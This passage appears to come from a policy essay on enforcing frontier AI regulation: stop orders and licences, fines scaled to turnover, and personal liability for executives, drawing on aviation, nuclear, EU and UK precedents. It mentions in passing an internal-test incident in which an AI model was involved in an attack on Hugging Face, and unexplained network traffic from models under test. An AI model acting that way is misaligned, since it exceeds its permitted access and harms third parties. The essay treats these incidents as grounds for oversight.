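Aviation uses both licences and stop orders, and both failed at first with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in March 2017, after Boeing had to show that it was safe. But the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing had not made clear how strongly a new flight-control system could push the nose down.

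A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, even after its own analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one the next day after new evidence linked the two crashes.

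The FAA's estimate would be a hard case under section 8 because it predicted a crash every few years on average, with no date for the next one. The risk was present from the first day under the broad reading of "imminent", but the narrow reading would have required the secretary to wait, much as the FAA did. A lawmaker who wants a regulator to act on such evidence should state that a serious continuing risk is enough.

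After the grounding, the burden moved to Boeing to redesign the software and satisfy the FAA before the aircraft could fly again. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Under section 8's 90-day limit, the government would have needed seven separate findings to keep a model offline for that long. The FAA's approach is better suited to a fault that takes years to fix, while the 90-day limit protects a developer from officials who have lost interest in the case.

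A nuclear regulator has shut down a licensed plant without an accident. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The commission could act without predicting a disaster because staff had broken the operating rules that came with the plant's licence. The company kept its licence but had to show that it had changed its management before it could restart the plant, which did not run again until 1989.

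The Secretary of Commerce could not respond in the same way to a developer whose staff ignored security alerts, unless the alerts revealed an imminent catastrophe. A regulator could respond if the developer's licence set conditions, for example that staff must investigate unexplained network traffic from a model under test. The regulator would then only have to prove that nobody had investigated. It could suspend the licence for that breach, as the nuclear commission did, and withdraw it completely only if the company would not or could not correct the fault.

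### Models that many people depend on

Regulators rarely withdraw permission for something that many people use, because the disruption is immediate and the danger is often uncertain. Even a product that doesn't work can take years to remove. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on limited evidence. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer asked for a hearing, and doctors could still prescribe the drug until the agency withdrew approval in April 2023.

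The same could happen with a model that hospitals, banks and software companies have built into their work. If developers believe that the regulator would never accept the disruption, the threat of withdrawal has little effect on them. A company-wide licence makes the problem worse, because withdrawing it would take every model offline, including the safe ones.

Partial restrictions are the best reply to this objection. A section 8 order can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, and it can depend on whether the developer has installed specified safeguards. For example, the secretary could prohibit a model from running cyber tools on its own but still let it answer customers' questions, or could allow access only through accounts that the developer monitors. The staged return of Mythos 5 followed this approach. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the government also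 asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The June order divided users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, so everyone lost access. A regulator should instead restrict access using distinctions that the developer's systems already make, such as the type of account or the functions available to it. It should ask the auditor what those distinctions are before an emergency.

Stopping a model in its first weeks also disrupts fewer established services than stopping it a year later, and customers can often return to the previous model. Lawmakers could require developers to keep an older, safer model available for a set period after each release. This would use computing power, but it would make a stop order much more credible.

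### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, other people can copy and run them without the developer's help. Section 8 would let the secretary order the developer to stop distributing new copies, and a website that knowingly kept distributing them with the developer might also have to stop. The order probably wouldn't cover someone who had already downloaded the weights and runs them at home, and nobody could find all the copies.

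Neither a stop order nor the withdrawal of a licence can undo the release of a model's weights. The decision has to come before release, which is the strongest argument for requiring permission. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a significant change, but it only requires the developer to publish a report before or at the same time as the release. The secretary could issue an emergency order beforehand, but would have to learn of the plan and prove imminent danger in time.

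A lawmaker could require approval only for publishing the weights of frontier models and rely on stop orders for models that developers keep on their own computers. The developer would then have the burden of proof when a mistake would be permanent, and the government would have it when officials could still correct one. Researchers and small companies that depend on downloadable models would be hurt most, since some releases would come later or not at all. Those delays and lost releases might be acceptable for the few models above the frontier threshold but would be hard to justify for smaller ones.

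### Use inside the company

An approval rule that applies only to release leaves the developer free to use a dangerous model itself. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so requiring approval before a public launch would not have prevented it. Market withdrawal under the EU AI Act has the same limit. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

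Section 8 covers internal use and development, so the secretary could stop a model that has never been released to customers. A complete ban might also stop engineers from repairing the model. The secretary could avoid this by using the power to restrict particular purposes. An order could prohibit the company from using the model to write its code or connecting it to the internet, and still allow named staff to test repairs on isolated computers.

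An order to stop using a model internally would be difficult to enforce because outsiders couldn't see whether the developer had complied, whereas customers notice within minutes when a developer withdraws a public model. The regulator would need records of which models ran on the company's computers and who started them, and someone independent to check that the records were complete. An auditor who already had access to those systems could start checking on the day of the order.

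## Setting fines that matter to a large developer

A stop order keeps a dangerous model from doing harm, but customers also lose its benefits. With a fine, the model can stay in use, and the regulator relies on executives to decide in advance that a breach isn't worth the penalty. The maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million in the US state laws barely affect that decision for a company that takes in tens of millions of dollars a day.

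### When a breach pays

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the reprint of an essay from 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources some other way. The expected value of an offence to the offender, V, is

V = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

- p is the probability that the authorities convict the offender.
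- f is the punishment, converted into money.
- Y is what the offender gets from the offence.
- U is the offender's utility function, which converts an amount of money into how much the offender values it.

A company that values every extra dollar equally doesn't need U, and the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. Its executives will compare this with the profit from complying. If G is the extra profit from the breach before any fine, the breach pays whenever

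G > p × f

A fine deters a breach only if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds what the developer gains. Taking back only the gain is not enough unless the regulator catches every breach. If a breach earns $100 million and the chance of a fine is 20%, the fine has to exceed $500 million, five times the gain.

Under an audit law, p is the product of three chances: that the auditor finds the breach, that the regulator brings a case, and that the regulator wins. Suppose an auditor has a 50% chance of finding a certain breach, and the regulator brings a case on half of such findings and wins 80% of its cases. Then p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If there were no auditor and outsiders noticed only one such breach in eight, p would be 5%, assuming the regulator brought and won cases at the same rates. In this example, the audit quadruples the expected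 penalty without changing the fine.

A lawmaker could also leave the probability of punishment, p, low and raise the fine, f, which costs less because detection takes staff. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine, but this would be a bad policy for frontier AI. One reason, which Becker mentions, is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, so raising f can lower p. Regulators and auditors may hesitate for the same reason.

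In Becker's model, offenders who like taking risks respond more to a higher probability of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size. Executives who believe that the first company to build a much better model will win most of the market arguably fit this description. The US crime data Becker cites are consistent with the model, but they cover felonies such as robbery and burglary, and a board of directors may behave differently.

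One advantage of fines in this theory is that, apart from the cost of collection, they only move money from the offender to the public, while most other punishments also use up resources. In the invented example of 100 models, each three-month suspension cost $500 million, which nobody received. If a fine would deter a breach just as well, it is cheaper.

### Three fines for a developer with $20 billion in revenue

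Suppose the invented developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. Its framework requires another month of testing, but it skips the tests and launches a month early. The new model adds 10% to that month's revenue, about $167 million, and $100 million of this is left after computing and other costs. The gain from the breach is therefore $100 million. With a 20% chance of each penalty, the comparison looks like this:

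| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in revenue | Expected penalty | Chance needed to outweigh the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed fine** | $3 million | 80 minutes | $0.6 million | Never enough |
| **$1 million a day for 180 days** | $180 million | 3.3 days | $36 million | 56% |
| **3% of annual turnover** | $600 million | 11 days | $120 million | 17% |

The developer would launch early under the fixed fine even if it were certain to pay. The daily penalty also fails to deter an early launch, even on the generous assumption that it accrues for 180 days. If the developer finished the missing tests a month after launch, it would owe for about 30 days, and the expected penalty would fall to $6 million.

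Only the turnover-scaled fine deters the breach, and it does so by a narrow margin. If the model added 15% to revenue instead of 10%, the developer would gain $150 million and would launch despite the fine.

A maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. The main argument for a percentage over a fixed sum is that the fine grows with the company, as the value of an early launch usually does. But if the chance of being fined is one in five, the expected fine is only about two days' revenue, so even the maximum deters only breaches that earn less than that. A month's lead over a rival could easily be worth more, especially if the customers it attracts stay.

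Smaller fines can still work for breaches that save little and are easy to detect, such as failing to submit an audit report. A 90% chance of a $3 million fine is an expected loss of $2.7 million, which is more than a developer would save by skipping any audit that costs less than that. The developer might still skip the audit if it feared what the auditor would find, so lawmakers should base this fine on how much the developer could gain by keeping those findings hidden.

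### How much of the ceiling regulators use

The $600 million in the example is the most the developer could pay, and regulators seldom charge the maximum. The best evidence comes from the Digital Services Act, which has a ceiling of 6% of worldwide turnover. As Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains, it requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and to have independent audits, much as an AI law might require of developers. Three of the Commission's cases have ended in these fines:

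| Company | Case opened | Decision | Time taken | Fine | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months | €120 million | Unclear, as X was a private company |
| **Temu** | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million | About 6% |
| **AliExpress** | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million | About 8% |

The figure for Temu, a Chinese-owned online retailer, uses the Commission's estimate of about €53 billion in turnover for 2025, which AsiaNews (2026) reports. The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys* instead uses the $55 billion revenue of Temu's parent, PDD, which puts the share nearer 7%. The AliExpress figure uses the €120 billion turnover of its parent, Alibaba. Temu's fine equaled about a day and a half of revenue, and AliExpress's slightly more.

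Officials in Temu's case stressed that the ceiling is a maximum, not a target, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. Eunews (2026) reports that the Commission treated the law's novelty as a reason for leniency toward AliExpress. A frontier AI law would be just as new, so its first fines will probably be low too. If the Commission used 7% of the AI Act's ceiling, the invented developer would pay $42 million. With a 20% chance of being fined, its expected penalty is $8.4 million against a gain of $100 million. Three cases are a small sample, and the Commission may impose larger fines as the law matures, but a developer's finance department will consider these figures before the ceiling.

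The Temu decision is more encouraging as a precedent for adequacy findings. The Commission fined Temu because its risk assessment wasn't good enough. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online retail rather than evidence about its own service. An independent testing organisation then bought products on the site for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests. A regulator could build a similar case against the developer with the 100-question quiz by showing that a realistic test gives a very different result.

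Nineteen months is a long wait when models change within weeks, and other cases take longer. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and had reached only preliminary findings on scam advertisements by 3 December 2026.

### Fines under appeal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a longer record, having applied since May 2018. It caps fines for the most serious breaches at 4% of worldwide turnover. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with complete details up to March 2026, totalling €6.11 billion and averaging €2.28 million. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) uses a different count and puts the total at €7.1 billion.

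A few huge fines account for much of the total under the GDPR. Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed the largest, €1.2 billion, on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the fine was a little over a quarter of the GDPR's ceiling. Regulators can therefore impose a much larger share of the ceiling than the 6% to 8% in the Temu and AliExpress cases.

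The Irish Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026 but had collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its own table. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Nearly all the larger fines are under appeal, including one of €225 million on WhatsApp from August 2021. Under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect it during an appeal.

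The courts may still confirm most of these fines, so the chance that a company will eventually pay may be much higher than 0.5%. But appeals can also succeed. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court upheld the fine in March 2025. CMS reports that a Luxembourg court set the fine aside a year later and sent the case back to the regulator.

Delay weakens a fine even if the company eventually pays it in full. Suppose the invented developer expects to pay its $600 million fine after five years of appeals and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime. The fine then costs it about $373 million in today's money, and the expected penalty falls from $120 million to $75 million. That is less than the $100 million it earns by launching early, so the early launch becomes profitable.

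Lawmakers can remove most of this advantage by charging interest from the date of the decision, or by making the company deposit the money before it appeals. Under EU budget rules, a company that appeals a Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so a fine under the AI Act should be harder to postpone than an Irish one. X filed three appeals against its Digital Services Act fine in February 2026, and AliExpress has said it will appeal too.

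### Whether companies behaved better afterwards

Companies' behavior after these fines is harder to interpret. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that in October 2026, five months after the fine, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its violations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports a preliminary finding in November that Temu also lacked effective measures to reduce the risk of illegal products. That finding may concern conduct from before the plan, so it doesn't prove that the fine failed. But it suggests that a company can improve its risk assessment on paper while the risk remains.

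Meta's record is mixed evidence on whether the threat of a fine changes a large company's behavior. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users easily accessible complaints systems. Under the Digital Services Act a company can avoid a fine by making such commitments, so the threat of a fine may have been enough to secure them. But in the case about scam advertisements, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If that is right, four years under a 6% ceiling on fines did little to make Meta deal with a risk it had identified itself. Meta can still contest the finding.

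Systematic research offers limited help in setting fines. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier studies, found that fines are the part of GDPR enforcement most studied empirically, but the studies it describes mostly compare fines between countries or try to predict their size.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that after France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, traffic from EU users fell by a further 5.1% relative to traffic from other users of the same websites. One possible explanation is that the publicity made enforcement more credible across Europe, but the study could not separate the fine's effect from other trends. It also measured website visits rather than whether companies obeyed the law.

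The case for scaling fines to turnover therefore rests more on Becker's arithmetic than on proof that such fines have worked. The arithmetic is still useful for ruling out fines that are plainly too small.

### What the fine should be a percentage of

Turnover is easy to find in a company's accounts, but a fine based on it can be too small to matter to some AI developers, because they spend far more than they earn. Suppose a laboratory has a turnover of $200 million and spends $5 billion a year on AI development. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $6 million, so the AI Act's alternative ceiling of €15 million would apply instead, which is still tiny compared with the laboratory's budget. A fine of 3% of its spending would be $150 million.

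The FRONTIER Act already uses spending on AI development to decide which companies it covers, so the regulator would have the figure. If fines were based on spending too, the law should exclude safety research so that a careful company doesn't face a larger fine. The law would also have to value any computing power that a developer might receive from an investor in exchange for shares. The simplest rule is to cap fines at a percentage of turnover or of spending, whichever gives the higher amount.

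Lawmakers must also decide whose turnover counts. The Commission considered Alibaba's turnover when it set AliExpress's fine, as The Corner's *AliExpress hit with largest fine imposed to date* reports. Its decision against X targeted Elon Musk and xAI Holdings as well as X, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The AI Act's article on fines refers only to the developer's own worldwide turnover and doesn't mention a parent company. A laboratory owned by a much larger group could argue that the parent's revenue is irrelevant, and a group could move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. A new law should count the whole group's turnover. A conglomerate will call this disproportionate if AI is a small part of its business, but the regulator can respond by setting the fine below the ceiling.

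The base that best fits Becker's formula is the gain from the breach, which is then divided by the chance of punishment. For the early launch, the fine would be $100 million divided by 20%, or $500 million. The EPA already bases part of its fines on the gain. Under the AI Act's article on fines, the European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The article doesn't list the gain, but it requires fines to be "dissuasive", which gives the Commission an opening to consider it.

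The gain is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the developer would have earned by waiting. The best evidence is probably the developer's own revenue forecast for the launch, and an audit law could require developers to keep these forecasts. The chance of punishment is even harder to estimate, so a lawmaker might set a multiple in advance, for example up to five times the gain. If the regulator can't prove any gain, it can use the percentage of turnover or spending instead.

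A daily penalty for missing an ordered correction avoids the need for these estimates, because the failure is easy to prove and the chance of punishment is close to 100%. But the penalty must still exceed what the developer earns by not complying. In the invented case, the developer earns about $3.3 million a day from selling the untested model, so it would rather pay $1 million a day than withdraw it. The $10 million a day that the FRONTIER Act sets for defying an emergency order would be enough.

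The Digital Services Act scales its daily penalties to the company's size. Peers gives the maximum as 5% of annual turnover per day, which would be $1 billion a day for the invented developer. The Commission describes it as 5% of average daily turnover, or about $2.7 million a day, which is slightly too little to make delay unprofitable in this example. A penalty that started at $2.7 million a day and doubled every two weeks would soon be enough, without being ruinous for a short delay.

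The AI Act is unclear about whether the Commission can charge a developer by the day. Its article on fines mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in the rules for setting the amount, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its power lists only fines. A developer would probably challenge a daily charge.

Daily penalties can't replace a lump-sum fine, because they don't penalize a breach that is already over. A developer that launches a month early and completes its tests before the regulator acts has nothing left to correct. The lump sum has to cover what the developer gained before the regulator's order, while the daily penalty has to cover what it would gain by ignoring that order.

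### Who ends up paying

A fine comes out of the company's money, so its investors bear the loss first, although few of them had any say in the launch. They can press managers to take fewer risks, which is partly what the fine is for. But people who invest in frontier AI often accept large losses for the chance of an enormous return, and they may prefer a company that launches early and is sometimes fined. The executives who approved the launch may keep their bonuses even if the company is fined.

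A one-off fine is less likely than regular fines to be passed on to customers. It doesn't change the cost of serving the next customer, and a developer that raises its prices to recover the money may lose business to rivals. But if every developer expects regular fines, they may all build the fines into their prices. Regulators can reduce this risk by sharply increasing fines for repeated breaches, so that no company can budget for a steady amount.

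Some developers couldn't pay a large fine. If a company has $300 million in assets and no other source of money, a $600 million fine deters it no more than a $300 million one, because either would bankrupt it. If its model could cause $10 billion of harm, the most it can lose is 3% of that. A company close to failure has even less to lose and may gamble on an early launch to save itself. Creditors could also sell a bankrupt company's model weights, possibly to a less careful buyer.

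One remedy is to secure some of the money in advance. US law requires coal companies to post a bond before they start mining, so that the government can restore the land if the company can't. A frontier AI law could require a developer without enough assets to provide a bond or bank guarantee when it registers. The issuer would then have its own reason to read the audit reports, and it could charge a careless developer more. The requirement would be hardest on new laboratories, which would have to tie up capital or pay a fee before they had earned anything. Lawmakers could limit that burden by applying the requirement only to companies that train models above the frontier threshold and by reducing the bond after several good audits.

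## Making executives personally answerable

Even when a developer pays a large fine, the executives who approved the breach may lose nothing. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that personal liability makes leaders look for dangers that aren't on the safety checklist, hear bad news early and accept delays. Tsetis co-founded a supplement company whose leaders carried such liability, and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. This is one founder's experience. The longer records of personal liability in US company law and UK banking law are mixed.

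### What the authorities would have to prove

Suppose the invented developer promised 30 days of attack testing, stopped after 25, and showed its auditor a log with 30 days in it. Four forms of personal liability could apply to its executives:

| Form | What the authorities must prove | Useful evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed certificate** | The statement was false and the signatory knew it | A message telling the chief executive that testing had stopped early |
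| **Duty to take reasonable steps in a named area** | The company broke a rule in that area, and the executive did less than the job reasonably required | The head of testing never compared the log with the test results |
| **Crime of obstruction or wilful breach** | The executive meant to obstruct the authorities or break the rule | An instruction to change the log before the auditor saw it |
| **Loss of pay or a ban from office** | For pay, sometimes only that the company misreported; for a ban, usually that the executive is unfit for the job | The true test record and, for a ban, the executive's own part in hiding it |

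Certificates and criminal offences depend on what one person knew or intended, which is hard to prove if bad news never reaches the executive. A criminal conviction also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A duty to take reasonable steps doesn't require proof of knowledge, so executives gain nothing by avoiding questions. But frontier AI has few agreed standards for deciding what was reasonable.

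### Signing for a company's accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that Section 302 makes the chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify the accuracy of financial filings and vouch for the internal controls behind them. They must also confirm that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

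Section 906 requires a second certificate and attaches criminal penalties to it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002) describes two levels of penalty. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the executive does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Both levels require knowledge, so a careless chief executive who believes a false report commits neither offence.

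Congress also set no express penalty in section 906 for an executive who signs nothing at all (Business Crimes Bulletin, 2002). The Justice Department later confirmed that it could use other criminal provisions, in a letter that Biden placed in the Senate's record (*Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, Biden, 2003). An AI law should state the penalty for not signing.

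The same act made it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to falsify or destroy records to obstruct any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, including one that the person only expects. The offence also applies outside finance. If the FRONTIER Act made audits a federal matter, prosecutors could probably charge an executive who ordered staff to rewrite test logs with this offence. They would have more difficulty if only Illinois required the audit.

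Prosecutors have rarely relied on the certificates. Madigan's *SOX* reports that only a handful of cases under Sarbanes-Oxley had reached court four years after it passed. A federal task force on corporate fraud counted 1,236 convictions, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers, but Plourd reports that only three of the chief financial officers were convicted of directly violating the act. These numbers understate the act's effect somewhat, because more than 75% of the cases ended in plea deals, which the task force credited the act with helping to secure. Prosecutors could also bring fraud charges that did not depend on a certificate.

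It was hard to prove that executives knew their certifications were false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Regulators have had some success with smaller companies. Compliance Week's *SEC brings new actions for certification violations* describes cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against the top executives of two small companies.

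After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US executives to certify their companies' accounts, some executives seem to have changed how they manipulated earnings. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that manipulation through accounting adjustments had been rising before the act and fell afterwards, while manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting spending to lift a quarter's profit, became more common. They could not separate the effect of certification from the effects of the rest of the act or the shock of the accounting scandals. AI law could create a similar problem, because executives who must certify that tests are complete may start to prefer easier tests.

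Sarbanes-Oxley also lets the SEC recover executives' pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and share awards they received in the 12 months after it published the false accounts, plus any profits they made from selling its shares in that period. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the misconduct need not be their own. The SEC can ask a court to ban an unfit person from running a public company.

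Losing pay can matter much more to a rich executive than a fine. Suppose the invented developer's chief executive owns shares worth $500 million, and an early launch raises their value by 2%, or $10 million. With a 20% chance of punishment, a $5 million fine has an expected cost of $1 million. If the penalty is forfeiting $100 million of shares, the expected cost is $20 million, which is more than the executive gains by launching early.

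### Named responsibilities in UK banks

The UK took a different approach after the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers were protected by an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* recounts. Regulators could seldom blame any individual for a decision made by a whole committee.

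Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities and needs a regulator's approval before taking the job. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps but dropped the idea before the regime started, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

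A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can be convicted of a separate crime and imprisoned for up to seven years. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that their conduct fell far below what was reasonable. An equivalent for frontier AI would apply only after a catastrophe, when deterrence had already failed.

By 2020, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers and imposed one fine. The total is low partly because the regime was new to most firms. It covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions from the start, but about 48,000 other firms joined only in December 2019. New investigations into individuals rose from 2 in 2016 to 11 in 2019, according to a separate FCA reply.

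Few of those investigations led to penalties. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* names Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, as the only senior manager punished. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports that 1.5% of investigations led to enforcement and that over half were still open.

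Two later cases are closer to what a frontier AI regulator would face. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other bank regulator, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts in 2018. Abarca had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The other case again concerned Staley, who in 2019 approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on his holding senior posts. Both cases took about five years or more, and a frontier developer might release dozens of models in that time.

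The regime may have changed behaviour without many cases. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But the firms were assessing themselves and reporting to their own regulator. *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026) notes that the regime is credited with raising standards, but that firms complain about its cost and administrative burden.

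### Naming a manager when the regulator asks for information

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* has a narrower duty that would suit audits well. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company fails to comply and the manager did not take "all reasonable steps" to prevent that failure, the manager commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

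Prosecutors would have to prove both the company's offence and the manager's failure. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the named manager to be someone who plays a significant role in running the relevant activities and could reasonably be expected to ensure compliance. The company must tell the manager about being named, and a manager who did not know has a defence. A named manager also commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from destroying the information.

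Managers can also be liable when a company fails to comply with an audit notice, according to RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*. For certain other offences by the company, an officer is liable for consenting to the offence, conniving in it or allowing it through neglect. Neglect is the easiest of these to prove, because the officer need not have known about the offence.

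In December 2025 Ofcom fined a file-sharing service £20,000 for ignoring an information notice (Kingsley Napley, 2026). Once Ofcom has fined a company for such a failure, prosecutors can no longer charge the named manager over it. Ofcom therefore has to choose between a quick fine and a slow prosecution, and it will usually choose the fine. An AI law should allow the company to be fined and the manager to be prosecuted for the same failure.

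### What the AI laws and bills provide

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, puts the penalties for audit failures on the developer. No executive has to certify anything, and only the auditors have to sign audit reports and opinions. The auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework, but the bill doesn't penalise those staff for failing to use that power. An executive could go to prison for wilfully directing a breach of an emergency order, but that offence is unrelated to the audit.

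The EU AI Act's fines for frontier models and the penalties in the Illinois audit law also fall on the developer, although individuals may still be liable under general criminal or company law.

Two other bills would penalize different conduct, regardless of what an auditor finds. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The other, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence, and MeriTalk reports that people who broke its rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

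Congress could quite easily add a certificate to the FRONTIER Act by making a very large developer's chief executive sign the report that the company already has to send the Commerce Department after each adequacy assessment. The chief executive would then be the named author of any false account of the corrections.

### Who would sign at a frontier developer

Executives should certify facts that they can check. No one should have to certify that a model is safe, because nobody can know this, and a prosecutor could hardly prove that the signatory knew otherwise. A workable division might be:

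- The chief executive certifies that the company follows its published framework, apart from listed departures, and has told the auditor about every serious problem known to senior management.
- The head of testing certifies that the results are complete and come from the version the company plans to release.
- The head of security certifies that staff have investigated and recorded every serious alert, including unexplained network traffic from a model under test.
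- The head of research certifies that the list of models in use inside the company is complete.

All four could sign honestly at the developer with the 100-question quiz, because a certificate doesn't make a weak test better. A duty to take reasonable steps could cover the quiz, especially after an auditor had called it worthless in writing. The regulator would then ask what the head of testing did about the warning, which is easier to judge than whether the original test was good enough.

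Executives will often say they relied on a clean audit. If the offence requires knowledge, this is a strong defence unless they knew something the auditor didn't. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, its strength should depend on whether the audit covered the disputed matter, whether the model had changed since, and what the company had told the auditor. At today's assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer, so an executive who cites the audit may be relying on what their own staff told the auditor. Abarca's case shows that a manager can't always rely on someone else's assurance. A sensible rule would allow the defence only if the executive had given the auditor full access and disclosed known problems, much as section 302 requires.

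### Scapegoats, paperwork and silence

A developer might name a compliance officer who has no power to stop a launch, and blame that person afterwards. The Online Safety Act's definition of a senior manager reduces this risk. A frontier AI law could go further by requiring that whoever signs off on a release has written authority to delay it, and by making the chief executive responsible for anything not assigned to someone else.

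Personal liability also produces defensive paperwork, as complaints about the UK banking regime suggest. Managers protect themselves by keeping records to show that they acted reasonably and by having subordinates sign smaller certificates. Some of this paperwork is useful, since a head of testing who demands a signed result from each team may discover a missing test. To limit the rest, lawmakers should require few certificates and keep them short.

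The most serious objection for audits is that executives may stop people from writing problems down. Tsetis expects personal liability to bring bad news to the top sooner, but if executives are liable only for what they knew, their lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by phone. A duty to take reasonable steps weakens the incentive to avoid written records, because ignorance is no defence if the executive should have asked. The law could also require written answers to safety warnings, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and protect the people who give them. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime to retaliate against anyone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. None of this would stop a determined executive from keeping a conversation off the record.

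Supporters of personal liability also have to explain why regulators use it so rarely. The chairman of Bovill, the consultancy that obtained the UK figures, told Financial Reporter that the low numbers suggest regulators are failing to use their powers. Consultancies like Bovill benefit from tougher enforcement, but the criticism is fair because over half the investigations are still open. Supporters can answer that a few cases may be enough to deter executives in an industry with so few leading companies, since every executive would hear about them. That is plausible but untested. A lawmaker who doubts it should rely mainly on recovering pay and on temporary bans, which need less proof, and reserve prison for executives who lie to the auditor or destroy evidence.

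## Publishing audit findings

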